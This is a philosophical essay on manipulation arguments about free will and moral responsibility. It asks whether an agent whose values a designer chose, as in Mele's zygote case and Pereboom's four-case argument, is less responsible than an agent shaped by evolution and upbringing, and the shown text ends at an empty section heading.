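# Whether an intending designer differs from evolution and upbringing as a source of values

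## The question, and the cases used to test it

Nobody chooses the values they start out with. Natural selection shaped some of a person's dispositions, and parents, teachers and culture shaped many of the rest. An agent's values could also come from a designer, someone who chose them on purpose and either created the agent with them or put them there later. Philosophers have explored this possibility mostly through invented cases. Those who work on free will and moral responsibility disagree about whether an agent with a designer is less free, less responsible for what it does, or less the owner of its values than an agent whose values came from evolution and upbringing.

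Two men each kill a neighbour for money. They have the same values and reach the same decision by the same reasoning, and neither is ill or under threat. A designer made one of them so that he would commit this murder. The other was born in the ordinary way and happened to turn out the same. Many people who hear a story like this feel that the designed man deserves less blame. Yet examining the two men on the day of the killing would reveal no difference between them. Any difference that affects how much blame they deserve must lie in the past, in what the designer wanted, knew or was able to do. If there is no such difference, they deserve the same blame, whether that is a great deal or none.

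### Determinism, responsibility and Frankfurt's story

The question belongs to an older dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, defines it more strictly as the thesis that a complete statement of the facts at any time in the remote past, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails every fact about what happens afterwards. Compatibilists think people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this.

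Responsibility here means deserving blame or praise for an act because of how one came to do it. McKenna follows the philosopher Derk Pereboom in treating this desert as basic, which means that someone who freely does what she knows to be wrong deserves blame just for having done it, whether or not blaming her would deter anybody. Free will is then the control over one's conduct that such desert requires. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, add that the dispute concerns direct responsibility, not responsibility that derives from an earlier act, as when a drunk driver may be to blame for a crash only because he was to blame for drinking.

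Compatibilists must explain what makes people responsible, if it is not independence from earlier causes. McKenna draws on four well-known proposals. A. J. Ayer required that the agent act in character and be free of irresistible desires. Harry Frankfurt required that she endorse, at a higher level, the desire that moves her. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza required that she respond to reasons in a stable and sane pattern, and R. Jay Wallace that she be able to govern her conduct by moral reasons. Compatibilists hold that a person could meet all of these conditions in a deterministic world.

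A traditional objection is that a person in such a world can never do anything other than what she does. Frankfurt answered it in 1969 with a story. Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Without Jones's knowledge, Black wants him to do it and has arranged to make him shoot if he is about to hold back. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems to be to blame, since he would have deliberated and acted in the same way without Black.

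Philosophers call stories like this Frankfurt cases. They remain controversial, but many compatibilists and several incompatibilists accept Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. Those who accept it have mostly stopped arguing about alternatives and now argue about what makes a person the right kind of source of her own acts. Designers matter to this debate because an agent whose values someone else selected looks more like a puppet than the source of her acts.

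### Chuck and Sally, Ernie and Bernie

Alfred Mele, who is undecided about compatibilism, supplied most of the standard cases. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) begins with two of them.

Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, though not wholeheartedly. He freely set out to become wholehearted about torturing animals and bullying vulnerable people, and he succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man named Don.

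Sweet Sally went to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth, and her character ruled out any desire to seriously harm anyone. Overnight, a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She had always found him unpleasant, but the desire surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and sees no good reason not to act on it if she can get away with it. She makes a plan and kills him that afternoon.

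When they kill, Chuck and Sally have similar values and powers of reasoning, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible for killing and Sally is not. Sally's case is one of mid-life manipulation, because she already had a character when the psychologists replaced her values.

This pair is a rather untidy test of what a designer contributes. Chuck had no manipulator, but he also worked on his own character more deliberately than most people ever do. Sally lost her old character as well as gaining a new one, and some readers may be reacting to the loss. Mele's other famous case removes both complications.

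Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to occur thirty years from now. From her knowledge of the universe's complete state and laws, she deduces that if she creates a zygote with a specific constitution in a woman named Mary, it will develop into a man who will bring about the event. Thirty years later, he will judge after rational deliberation that it is best to do a certain act, A, and his doing it will cause the event. She creates the zygote, and it develops into Ernie. He grows up mentally healthy and unusually self-controlled, he deliberates reliably, and nobody ever coerces him or tampers with his mind. Then he does A. This is a case of original design, meaning that Diana does all her work before Ernie exists.

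Bernie is Ernie's double in another deterministic world. His zygote had the same constitution but formed in the ordinary way, and he lives exactly the same life, including doing A after thirty years. De Marco and Cyr expect many readers to excuse Ernie for doing A, either completely or at least more than they would excuse Bernie.

Such readers may only be transferring blame from Ernie to Diana, the goddess who designed him. Mele allows for this by supposing that Diana is mad and so not responsible for anything, which means there is nobody to transfer the blame to. A smaller worry is that "manipulation" may be the wrong word, since Mele doubts that anyone can manipulate a person who does not yet exist. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, replies that the choice of word makes no substantive difference, and that "programming" or "designing" would do as well.

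### The manipulation argument

Incompatibilists use these cases against compatibilism. In outline their argument has three steps:

1. The manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible in doing what the manipulator arranged.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility separates that agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So no ordinary agent in a deterministic world is free or responsible, and compatibilism is false.

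Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, calls the argument's first step the victim premise and its second the no-difference premise. The victim premise rests entirely on the reader's reaction to the story, so a reader who thinks Ernie is plainly to blame can reject the argument at that step. The no-difference premise needs an argument, and for Ernie's case Mele offers one on the incompatibilist's behalf: Ernie had no say in what produced his zygote, the state of the rest of the universe at the time, or the laws of nature. The same is true of Bernie, his undesigned double, so if these facts deprive Ernie of responsibility, they deprive Bernie of it too.

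Pereboom supports the same premise with four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons while meeting all the compatibilist conditions listed above. In the first case, neuroscientists control Plum's mental states directly, from moment to moment. In the second, they cannot control him directly but programmed him at his creation to reason in an often selfish way. In the third, there are no neuroscientists, and Plum has the same selfishness because his family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom argues that no case differs in a relevant way from the next, so anyone who excuses Plum in the first case must also excuse him in the fourth. He adds that the best explanation of why Plum is not to blame in any of the cases is that causes beyond his control determined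 his decision.

McKenna sorts the possible replies into two kinds. In a hard-line reply, the compatibilist rejects the victim premise and accepts that manipulated agents can be responsible. In a soft-line reply, the compatibilist grants that they are not responsible but rejects the no-difference premise. McKenna takes the hard line and runs Pereboom's series backwards. He argues that a fair-minded person who has not yet made up her mind about determinism should be undecided about the normal Plum. If neighbouring cases really are alike, she should also be undecided about each earlier case, back to the Plum manipulated by neuroscientists. If the argument works, it shows that this Plum's innocence is less obvious than it looked, but not that he is responsible.

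Anyone who takes the soft line has to say what the difference is, and one candidate is the designer. The risk is always that an opponent will rebuild the case without that difference. Cyr gives an example in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. A compatibilist might say that the problem in a case like Sally's is that someone altered her character without her consent. But Diana never alters Ernie's character, because she finishes her work before he has one, and many people still excuse him.

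Kearns thinks the argument fails whether or not Diana's role helps to explain why Ernie is unfree. If it does, Ernie differs from an ordinary determined person in a way that matters, and the no-difference premise is false. If it doesn't, we should still be able to judge Ernie unfree when her plan fails. Kearns tests this by changing the case. In one version, Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life quite unlike the one she planned. In another, she neither plans nor predicts his life. Kearns says only a committed incompatibilist would call these men unfree.

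Incompatibilists have an answer, which Pereboom takes from Spinoza. People think they are free because they do not see the causes of what they want, and a manipulator makes such causes visible. If that is right, then when the plan is spoiled, readers are less inclined to judge Ernie unfree because the causes, though still present, are hidden again. So the weaker reaction to Kearns's cases is evidence that the designer affects people's verdicts, but it leaves open whether the designer should.

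Mele has also altered Pereboom's programming case so that it no longer depends on determinism. In his version, there is a tiny chance every few seconds that the program will incapacitate Plum. It never does, and Plum kills White as before. His act is no longer inevitable, but Mele judges him no more responsible than in the original case. If Mele is right, we can ask what a designer takes away from an agent without first settling anything about determinism.

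### Two explanations of the verdicts

Those who agree that Sally or Ernie is not fully responsible give two main explanations, which De Marco contrasts in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. On a manipulator-focused view, the agent is not fully responsible because a manipulator is present. On a bypassing view, the reason is that she acts on attitudes she acquired in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess a value critically and keep or drop it.

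Manipulator-focused views fit both of Mele's victims. The psychologists' will is behind what Sally does and Diana's will is behind what Ernie does, but no other agent's will is behind what Bernie does. These views have difficulty with cases that have no manipulator. If a freak electromagnetic storm had rewritten Sally's values overnight, many people would excuse her just as readily. Defenders of these views often accept that she would be responsible in the storm case.

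The storm case is easy for a bypassing theorist, because Sally's powers of assessment played no part in the change, whether psychologists or the weather caused it. Ernie's case is harder. He formed his values as he grew up, using the same capacities as Bernie equally well, so Diana did not bypass them. A bypassing theorist must therefore either treat the two men alike or find another reason to excuse Ernie. Fischer treats them alike and holds that Ernie is responsible, although Sally is not.

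Bypassing theorists also need to say how much bypassing is too much, because it happens all the time. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks and occasionally gives in to a resistible urge. It would be odd if his responsibility for a snack depended on whether the urge arose normally or came from someone flashing subliminal messages at him. De Marco and Cyr therefore describe the bypassing view as requiring a significant change in the agent's attitudes. They think every current view has some counterintuitive result.

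### Intent, foresight and control

Diana wants Ernie to do A, she knows that he will, and she could have built him to do something else. These three features can occur separately, but this case combines them, so it is hard to tell which one makes people excuse Ernie.

De Marco and Cyr describe a case of intent without skill, in which a novice neurosurgeon tries to turn Nelida, a woman as sweet as Sally once was, into a killer. The operation succeeds, and she kills her neighbour Juan. When the surgeon tries it on other people, most of them die during surgery, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. He got the result he intended with Nelida only by luck, and a slightly different plan would probably have failed.

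A goddess could foresee what Bernie will do without taking any part in making him or caring what he does. She would work out from the laws and the state of the world that he will do A, and would know as much about Bernie as Diana knows about Ernie.

The clearest case of control comes from Gideon Yaffe. A captor shuts a child in a dark room from a very early age to make him docile towards a monarch. Another child suffers the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. If the captor's prisoner began to develop a different outlook, the captor would notice and correct him, whereas nobody would correct the unlucky child. In Yaffe's phrase, "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner. The captor also has an intention, but Yaffe thinks this kind of tracking could happen without one, and illustrates this with a robotic tutor.

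Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones complicates any appeal to intent and control. Black wanted Jones to shoot Smith and could have made sure of it, so Jones, like a manipulated agent, had fewer lives available to him. But Black never intervened, and Jones seems to be to blame. De Marco and Cyr conclude that someone who excuses manipulated agents on Yaffe's grounds should also require that the manipulator actually intervened.

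## Replacing the designer with a blind cause

One way to find out whether a designer matters is to replace the designer with a blind cause and keep the rest of the story the same. In the altered story, called a natural-force case, the agent goes through the same change and performs the same act. If readers excuse her only when there is a designer, the designer is probably affecting their verdict. If they excuse her either way, something else is enough to excuse her.

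In De Marco and Cyr's version of the storm case, the storm's victim is Natalie, who was once as sweet as Sally. After the storm, she deliberates as Sally did and kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr expect many readers to excuse both women.

The idea predates the Natalie case. Mele has discussed such cases since 1995, including one in which a natural force field replaces the manipulators. In Pereboom's 2001 version, a machine comes into existence spontaneously and then manipulates someone. Because the machine has no maker, its effects don't come from anyone's plans. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson 2018) mentions another case, by Gunnar Björnsson, in which parasites alter their host's psychology.

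A philosopher can agree that the designer makes no difference without excusing the people in these stories. Frankfurt holds that it does not matter whether other people or natural forces shaped an agent, and Matheson lists him among the philosophers who take the hard line. Frankfurt looks instead at how an agent's desires fit together when she acts. If Sally and Natalie both fully endorse the desire to kill, he can hold both responsible.

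### What Natalie's case can prove

If Natalie is not responsible, then an agent can lose responsibility for acting on newly acquired values that nobody installed, so the excuse does not require a designer. Defenders of manipulator-focused views often avoid this conclusion by holding Natalie responsible, but they must then reject a verdict that many people find as natural as the one about Sally.

A designer might still be sufficient for an excuse, just as arson can burn down a house even though lightning can too. Sally may have two excuses: her values were replaced without involving her judgement, and her act carried out the psychologists' will. Natalie would have only the first, which may be enough on its own.

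Comparing how much blame Sally and Natalie deserve may not settle whether the psychologists' will makes a contribution of its own. If it does, we would expect Sally to be less responsible than Natalie. But if the overnight change has already removed all of Natalie's responsibility, a designer can't reduce Sally's any further. Neither woman would then deserve blame, even if designers generally do reduce responsibility. To isolate the designer's contribution, we need a change too slight to excuse anyone by itself.

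Mele's snacker, Carl, comes close, because he gives in to the manipulator's subliminal messages only about 5% of the time. If Mele is right that the origin of Carl's urges doesn't affect his responsibility, then a person who acts on an urge isn't excused merely because someone else caused it on purpose. This doesn't settle the case of a designer who chose all of someone's values.

Matheson, by contrast, thinks natural-force cases such as Natalie's show only that the controller need not have a mind. In his view, readers excuse manipulated agents because something covertly controls them, and a force without intentions can do this too. He points out that we already say bodily processes control a person's heart rate, and that anyone who dislikes the word "control" can say "power" instead.

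Matheson supports the claim that control is what matters by arguing that interfering with a person's brain is not enough to excuse her. If neuroscientists secretly removed a few of a woman's childhood memories and she later sent a rude e-mail, she could still be responsible for it. But losing a few memories is a small change, so the example does not rule out the bypassing theorist's explanation, which is that a large change excuses when it bypasses the agent's own powers of assessment. Matheson's broad sense of control also needs a limit, because genes and early upbringing have power over everyone.

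### Taking Diana away from Ernie

The test works differently for original design. If we remove the psychologists from Sally's story, we get Natalie, a victim of a freak event. Compatibilists and incompatibilists can agree that she is not responsible without settling their dispute about determinism. If we remove Diana from Ernie's story and let his zygote form naturally, we get Bernie. He is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and their dispute is about whether such people are responsible.

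If a reader excuses Ernie, whom Diana designed, but blames Bernie, who had a blind cause instead, a defender of a manipulator-focused view will say the reader has correctly noticed Diana's importance, while an incompatibilist will say the reader has overlooked that the causes of Bernie's act were just as far beyond his control. A reader who blames both men takes the hard line, and one who excuses both agrees with the incompatibilist. Each side can explain every possible result, so replacing Diana with a blind cause cannot decide between them.

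Patrick Todd defends the incompatibilist's use of the swap, in a passage that Matheson quotes. Suppose someone with no settled view about determinism hears Ernie's story and judges him unfree. The incompatibilist then points out that whatever makes Ernie unfree would also be present in an identical case where "blind natural causes have taken the place of an intentional agent." Todd accepts that Diana plays no part in making Ernie unfree, and holds that her presence only helps people see that something else does.

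Matheson thinks this undermines the original judgement. If readers excused Ernie because Diana controlled him, and now learn that her control was irrelevant, they have lost their reason for excusing him. They should withdraw the verdict about Ernie instead of extending it to Bernie.

Todd's defenders could answer that Diana's control is good evidence that Ernie is not responsible, even though it is not the reason he is not responsible. Matheson replies that manipulation seems like evidence only because it seems to excuse the agent, so anyone who denies that it excuses him needs another argument for treating it as evidence. Pereboom may be trying to provide one with his explanation, drawn from Spinoza, that a manipulator makes hidden causes visible. But this explanation assumes that readers are reacting to the causes themselves, and Matheson thinks they are reacting to Diana's control.

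Matheson also tries a smaller change, keeping the designer but removing her knowledge and her plan. She builds a zygote exactly like Ernie's, perhaps because she likes the look of it, with no idea what sort of person it will become. It grows into Lenny, who does A thirty years later. Matheson sees no clear reason to excuse Lenny and infers that design alone is not what excuses Ernie. Lenny resembles Ernie more closely than Bernie does, since someone deliberately made both Lenny's and Ernie's zygotes. Still, an incompatibilist who excuses Bernie will excuse Lenny too.

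### Plum and the random signals

Liu (2022), in *Manipulation and Machine Induction*, argues that natural-force cases support manipulator-focused views, which he calls the "another-agent reply" to the manipulation argument. Such cases are usually thought to count against these views. His main case adapts Pereboom's story about Professor Plum. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals act on his sense organs, causing his character, values and ways of reasoning and prompting particular thoughts in particular situations. Yet Plum thinks like an ordinary person and meets all the compatibilist conditions. Under the influence of the signals, he plans and carries out the murder of Ms. White.

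Liu claims that Plum is in the same position as any ordinary person in a deterministic world. Both owe their characters to causes that nobody directed, and both have the same control over what they do. Anyone who thinks that determined people can be responsible should therefore say the same of Plum. If Plum is responsible, a manipulator-focused view does not have to explain why he isn't, so his case is not a counterexample to it.

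Liu then presents a dilemma for compatibilists who excuse manipulated agents on grounds that don't mention another agent. If bypassing theorists say that Plum is not responsible because the machine's signals bypassed his control over his mental life, Liu thinks they must say the same of every determined person, and so give up compatibilism. If they say that Plum is responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a person replaces the machine and sends exactly the same signals, because they have no grounds for treating the two cases differently. This is the hard line they were trying to avoid. A compatibilist can blame Plum in the machine case and excuse him in the manipulation case only by appealing to the person sending the signals.

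De Marco replies that this dilemma depends on leaving the strength of the signals vague. The signals cannot be the only causes of Plum's thoughts, because a person reasons only if some of his mental states cause others in the right way. If Plum is to resemble an ordinary person, the signals must add to his normal mental life without replacing it, and De Marco's answer depends on how much they add. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) goes further in its reply to Pereboom's case of moment-to-moment control, arguing that such control undermines a person's ability to act intentionally as well as freely.

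To describe a strong influence, he adapts a condition from Mele, on which a person is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do anything of that kind.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. A very recent process that bypassed his capacities for control suddenly and radically transformed his values, so that the act now attracts him. He did not consent to this process and is not responsible for it.
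4. Because of the transformation, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or any ability to do otherwise depends entirely on new values that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

The inability in the last clause is like the one in Martin Luther's supposed remark that he could do no other. A person has it when his judgement is working properly and he sees so clearly what to do that he cannot choose differently. Mele's own wording refers to a manipulator, but De Marco removed the reference because Mele says elsewhere that his view also applies when there is no manipulator.

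Suppose one burst of signals transforms Plum in this way shortly before the murder. On Mele's condition he is not responsible, but De Marco sees no reason to extend that verdict to everyone in a deterministic world. Determinism does not remove people's capacity to assess their values or prevent them from using it when they acquire new ones. People sometimes act on attitudes that bypassed this capacity, as Carl does, but they need not have undergone a radical reversal.

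The signals might instead be weak. Liu himself compares them to provoking words from a friend who knows Plum well. De Marco agrees that this Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary determined person and that he is responsible. If a person sent the same weak signals, Plum would still be responsible, but this is hardly counterintuitive, since people are often to blame for what they do after a provoking remark. McKenna makes a similar point about influences that do bypass the agent's judgement, such as a lapse of attention caused by bad digestion or a quick rise in blood sugar. If a team of neuroscientists did no more than exert an influence like these, their interference would not obviously excuse the agent.

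So the bypassing theorist can excuse the Plum who undergoes a radical reversal and blame the Plum who is merely prompted. De Marco suggests that between these cases, responsibility may fall gradually as the change becomes larger. A person may later become responsible for acting on his new values if he has had a proper chance to drop them, learn to resist them, or fit them in with the rest of what he cares about.

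### A lifetime of small influences

A single burst of signals is still much simpler than Liu's story, in which the signals surround Plum as he grows up. De Marco admits that a lifetime of influences is hard to describe and even harder to judge. If Plum went through repeated radical reversals, the latest just before the murder, the bypassing theorist could excuse him as before. If every influence was mild, the theorist would probably hold him responsible, because he would be much like people who live with advertising and persuasive product design.

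To isolate what a designer contributes, suppose that a manipulator, instead of a random machine, sends Plum the same mild signals throughout his life so that he will eventually kill White. No signal is strong enough to excuse him by itself. If we excuse this Plum but blame the one who received the signals at random, our reason must involve the manipulator. The bypassing theorist could not explain why we judge them differently, since both Plums underwent the same changes in the same way.

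De Marco does not know what most people would say about the manipulated Plum. He warns that the description draws attention to the long series of nudges and away from the choices Plum made in response. Plum controlled each of these choices. Advertisers and political campaigners use repeated small influences to make people want a product or vote for a candidate, and most of us do not think this excuses all the resulting purchases and votes. But if someone remains confident that the manipulated Plum is not responsible, Plum's case favours a manipulator-focused view.

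The version in which Plum's values are radically reversed favours the other side. The machine alone transforms Plum, so a reader who excuses him cannot do so by appealing to a manipulator. Liu can reply that Plum is still responsible, but that means blaming him for a murder that his values had ruled out until a random signal replaced them. De Marco claims only that machine cases give bypassing theorists no reason to change their minds.

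### Whether a difference would rescue compatibilism

A compatibilist who finds a difference between manipulated agents and ordinary determined ones has defeated the no-difference premise. Kearns, Matt King and Markus Schlosser all argue that we excuse manipulated agents because of a feature that ordinary determined agents lack, so we cannot apply the same verdict to ordinary determined agents. Matheson agrees that this stops the manipulation argument, but he argues that it does not save compatibilism.

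Yet it leaves Ernie, the manipulated agent, unexplained. Compatibilists offer their conditions as sufficient for responsibility, and Ernie seems to meet every plausible condition they have proposed. If he is still not responsible, none of their proposals is sufficient, whatever we think about Bernie. Matheson calls this the control argument. Its single premise is that Ernie is a counterexample to all plausible current compatibilist conditions, and its conclusion is that compatibilism is false.

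Matheson points out that many compatibilists already argue this way among themselves. In a case that King adapted from Mele, Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is equally talented but less devoted to the job. Their dean has a team secretly erase Beth's competing values and implant Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new way of life, but many people judge that she is not responsible for what she does at first. Some compatibilists conclude from this case alone, without a premise about ordinary determined people, that responsibility depends on an agent's history as well as her present state of mind. Matheson thinks they therefore cannot object when someone uses Ernie's case in the same way.

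Mele objects that even if Ernie is a counterexample to every set of conditions proposed so far, somebody may yet propose a better one. Matheson answers that by this standard no counterexample could ever defeat a philosophical position, because nobody can rule out every future version of it. Mele would also have to give up his own argument against views that ignore history. Matheson thinks that until compatibilists explain Ernie's case, it is acceptable to conclude that they are wrong.

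That conclusion is too strong. Compatibilism is the claim that people whose actions are determined can be responsible for them, and this could be true even if nobody has yet stated the right conditions for responsibility. The control argument does show that a compatibilist who excuses Ernie has to say which requirement he fails. A hard-liner doesn't have to, because she denies that Ernie is a counterexample. Matheson himself has defended a hard-line reply, and in the end he asks compatibilists to respond to the manipulation cases.

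An obvious response is to require that no other agent covertly controls the person. The philosopher William Lycan considered this requirement and admitted that it looked "somewhat ad hoc". It also doesn't excuse Natalie, since no agent controls her. A requirement that rules out radical bypassing would excuse her but not Ernie. A compatibilist who wants to excuse them both therefore seems to need both requirements, or a single deeper one that explains both verdicts.

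Each requirement also needs support beyond the verdicts it was introduced to deliver. Matheson thinks even the ban on bypassing is ad hoc, since philosophers who believe that nobody could ever be responsible don't need it. But people can fairly be held responsible for their values partly because they have had a chance to assess and revise them, which is an independent reason for the ban. Ernie has had that chance, so if he should be excused and Bernie should not, the reason must be something Diana wanted, knew, or was able to make happen.

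## Intent: does being meant to act a certain way lessen responsibility?

Diana meant Ernie to do A, but nobody meant Bernie to do anything. Ziegler (2017) argues that this explains why manipulated agents seem not to be responsible. Their manipulators deliberately planned against them, whereas the causes of action in an ordinary deterministic world are blind. If that is right, a compatibilist can excuse Ernie and still blame Bernie.

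Yet a plan for how someone will act can't by itself lessen their responsibility. A mother may intend her daughter to become a surgeon, and a shopkeeper may intend his customers to buy the cheese by the till, but the daughter's career and the customers' purchases seem no less their own. Anyone who thinks intent reduces responsibility has to say which intentions do so and how they must be connected to the act.

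### Waller's principle

Robyn Repko Waller gives a precise answer, which De Marco and Cyr examine at length. According to her principle, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act than she otherwise would if three conditions hold:

1. Another agent has an effective intention that she do it.
2. That agent brings it about that she does it by intervening.
3. She did not deliberately get the other agent to have this intention.

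An effective intention is one that brings about what the agent intended. De Marco and Cyr point out that this has a weak reading, which allows the intention to succeed by a fluke, and a strong reading, which rules out flukes because the agent must bring about the result intentionally. Waller does not commit to either reading, but the choice matters for lucky manipulators such as the novice surgeon who turned Nelida into a killer. His intention is effective on the weak reading but probably not on the strong one.

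The second condition is there because of Frankfurt cases. Black got the shooting he wanted without having to intervene, and Jones still seems to be to blame. In Waller's more everyday example, Tom has a grudge against his boss and notices that someone has left the office safe open. He knows that his colleague Sam wants the cash, so he leaves the safe open, and Sam steals the money. Tom intended the theft and could have prevented it, yet this does not seem to lessen Sam's responsibility. Waller therefore counts actions and their consequences as interventions, but not omissions.

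This makes blame depend heavily on the difference between acting and refraining. Suppose Tom had found the safe locked and opened it himself. Sam would have faced the same temptation and given in for the same reasons, but under the principle he would deserve less blame. Waller could reply that the reduction is tiny.

The third condition rules out excuses that people arrange for themselves. A man who wants to start a bar fight but fears he will lose his nerve might bring a friend to goad him into it. He can't then excuse himself by saying that his friend meant him to throw the punch.

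Ernie meets all three conditions and Bernie fails the first. Sally meets them too, because the psychologists intended her to kill George and operated on her to make it happen. The principle does not count in Natalie's favour, since nobody intended anything for her.

Waller claims that such people deserve less blame, not that they deserve none. This makes the principle easier to accept but less useful against the manipulation argument, because Mele's no-difference premise is that there is no *significant* difference between Ernie's origin and a normal one, and a slight reduction in blame might not be significant. Waller adds that Diana's intention has an unusually wide scope, because the way she makes Ernie determines everything he ever does.

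De Marco and Cyr are not convinced, because if Diana's plan covers Ernie's whole life, the principle implies that he is somewhat less responsible for each of his other acts, but not that he is *much* less responsible for A. They allow an exception if some of his responsibility for A derives from earlier choices, since reduced responsibility for those choices would carry over to A. They also point out that Diana's plan need not be so broad. She might want Ernie to do A and have no attitude toward the rest of his life.

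Waller also needs a reason, independent of the verdict on Ernie, to think that intent matters. She offers two drivers from Mele's work. Van gets drunk at a party, drives home, and kills a pedestrian he is too drunk to see. Ike also kills a pedestrian he is too drunk to see, but only after someone has force-fed him alcohol and put him behind the wheel. Van is to blame and Ike isn't, and Waller suggests that the difference lies in the intentions of the person who did this to Ike. But Ike would be just as blameless if an accident he could not have foreseen had made him just as drunk. He seems to be excused because he had no control over getting drunk.

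### Carl's snack and a friend's suggestion

Waller's principle also applies to Carl, the snacker who receives subliminal messages, because the manipulator wants him to snack, intervenes, and sometimes succeeds. So Carl deserves less blame for the snacks the messages cause than for the ones he eats from ordinary urges, even if both kinds of urge feel the same and are equally easy to resist.

Some readers may accept this because subliminal messages seem underhand. De Marco and Cyr then replace the messages with a friend, who remarks that Carl has been cranky lately and suggests a Snickers bar, which Carl eats. The friend intended him to eat the bar and did something to bring it about, so the principle again reduces Carl's blame. It would also reduce the blame of almost anyone who acts on advice.

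Waller accepts consequences of this kind. In one of her examples, a violent man is already thinking of killing someone he hates, and a friend's suggestion persuades him to do it. She thinks he still deserves a great deal of blame, and that the difference the friend makes may be too small to notice.

The more serious difficulty is that many people think Ernie is *much* less responsible than Bernie, and the principle can't explain why Ernie's case differs so greatly from Carl's. De Marco and Cyr show this by giving both Ernie and Bernie a friend who suggests that they do A, so that the principle applies to both men. Waller could say that two intentions lie behind Ernie's act and only one behind Bernie's, but her three conditions don't determine how much each intention reduces responsibility.

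One possible fix is to make the reduction in responsibility depend on the manipulator's skill and power. Carl's friend can only make a suggestion and hope, whereas Diana could have made Ernie do almost anything. But Nelida's case is a problem for this proposal. Her surgeon was a novice with hardly any skill, yet she seems no more to blame than Sally, whose psychologists knew exactly what they were doing.

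### A zygote made to fit its circumstances

Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, distinguishes Ernie from Carl in a different way. He thinks the no-difference premise looks obvious only because people first compare how each zygote came about, which seems too remote to matter, and then separately compare how each man grew up and acted, which is the same for both. This leaves out the relation between the zygote and everything that later happens to it.

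A zygote has very few properties compared with the circumstances a person meets in thirty years. Diana could not have been sure that Ernie would do A if she had put his zygote just anywhere. She had to choose a zygote whose properties would interact with each later situation as she planned. Schlosser says the zygote and the circumstances are "rigged" to fit together. He compares this with a version in which Diana watches Ernie throughout his life and keeps adjusting his surroundings. In the original story she achieves the same result by doing all the work in advance, which Schlosser calls indirect manipulation.

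Schlosser does not think people are always excused when someone else has arranged their circumstances. In one example, Eduard has grown up normally in Diana's universe. Diana arranges a situation in which she knows he will make a promise and break it. Eduard seems just as responsible as he would be if the situation had arisen by chance, because it only brings out the character he already has. Other circumstances form a person's character in ways he is not responsible for, as many childhood experiences do. Still others transform it in ways for which he is partly responsible. But Schlosser's intuition is that if Diana arranged *all* the circumstances that form and transform Eduard, he would not be responsible for what he does.

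This gives a sensible verdict on Carl. His friend's suggestion draws on the character he already has, as the situation Diana arranges does with Eduard, so it lessens his responsibility little or not at all. Ernie's whole development, by contrast, fits somebody's plan.

However, Bernie is Ernie's double, so his zygote fits his circumstances just as well, but nobody planned the fit. Schlosser describes what Diana intended more fully than Waller does, but he still needs to claim that her intending it makes the difference, and he bases that claim on his intuition about Eduard. A reader who thinks Eduard is responsible in a life full of coincidences may not see why he would stop being responsible if someone had planned the same events.

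Schlosser answers the charge that a rule against such manipulation would be ad hoc. He says compatibilists and incompatibilists have always agreed that manipulation tends to undermine responsibility. They do agree about familiar kinds, such as drugging and brainwashing. But these also damage or bypass a person's judgement, which Diana never does to Ernie, so the agreement may not extend to him.

### Ideas that come from other people

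Eric Christian Barnes thinks that Diana's intention matters because it deprives Ernie of a kind of creativity. As De Marco and Cyr report his view, a person's idea is creative in this sense if he did not get it from his community. On this view, a person does something freely only if there is at least one nearby possible world in which he acts in a way that his community has not communicated to him. A nearby possible world is a way things could have gone that differs from what happened only in limited respects. The person doesn't have to actually be original, as long as he could easily have been.

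Barnes also says that a member of someone's community communicates an action to him if she grasps the idea of it, intends him to grasp it too, and does something that passes the idea on. Diana counts as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. Barnes therefore argues that whatever Ernie does, he is carrying out an idea that came from her. Bernie could easily have done something that nobody had communicated to him. Jones's case poses no problem, because Black stood by and communicated nothing.

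Ordinary parents also communicate ideas, many of them about how to behave, but Barnes's condition does not imply that everyone is therefore unfree. It requires only one nearby world in which the person does something his community has not communicated, and a normal upbringing leaves plenty of them. A girl whose parents teach her to be kind still has to work out what to say to a grieving neighbour, and she could easily have acted on that general idea in a way that never occurred to them. An upbringing would fail the condition only if it supplied every response the child might make, which even the strictest family could hardly manage.

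Still, Barnes's definition has an odd feature when applied to upbringing. To communicate an action, someone must intend the other person to grasp the idea, but need not intend them to act on it. A father who warns his son never to forge a cheque has therefore communicated forgery to him just as surely as a father who recommends it. Barnes's condition thus treats having one's ideas supplied by others as the threat to freedom, rather than being meant to act a certain way.

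De Marco and Cyr doubt that the condition even excludes Ernie. Barnes says that merely dropping hints, or drawing someone's attention to a sign one did not make, isn't communication. They can't see how building a zygote could be communication if those acts aren't. It is also unclear which worlds count as nearby. Whether Diana designs Ernie surely bears on whether he does A, so a world in which she leaves his zygote alone would seem to be nearby. In that world she communicates nothing to him, and he can act creatively after all.

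### A route through someone else's decision

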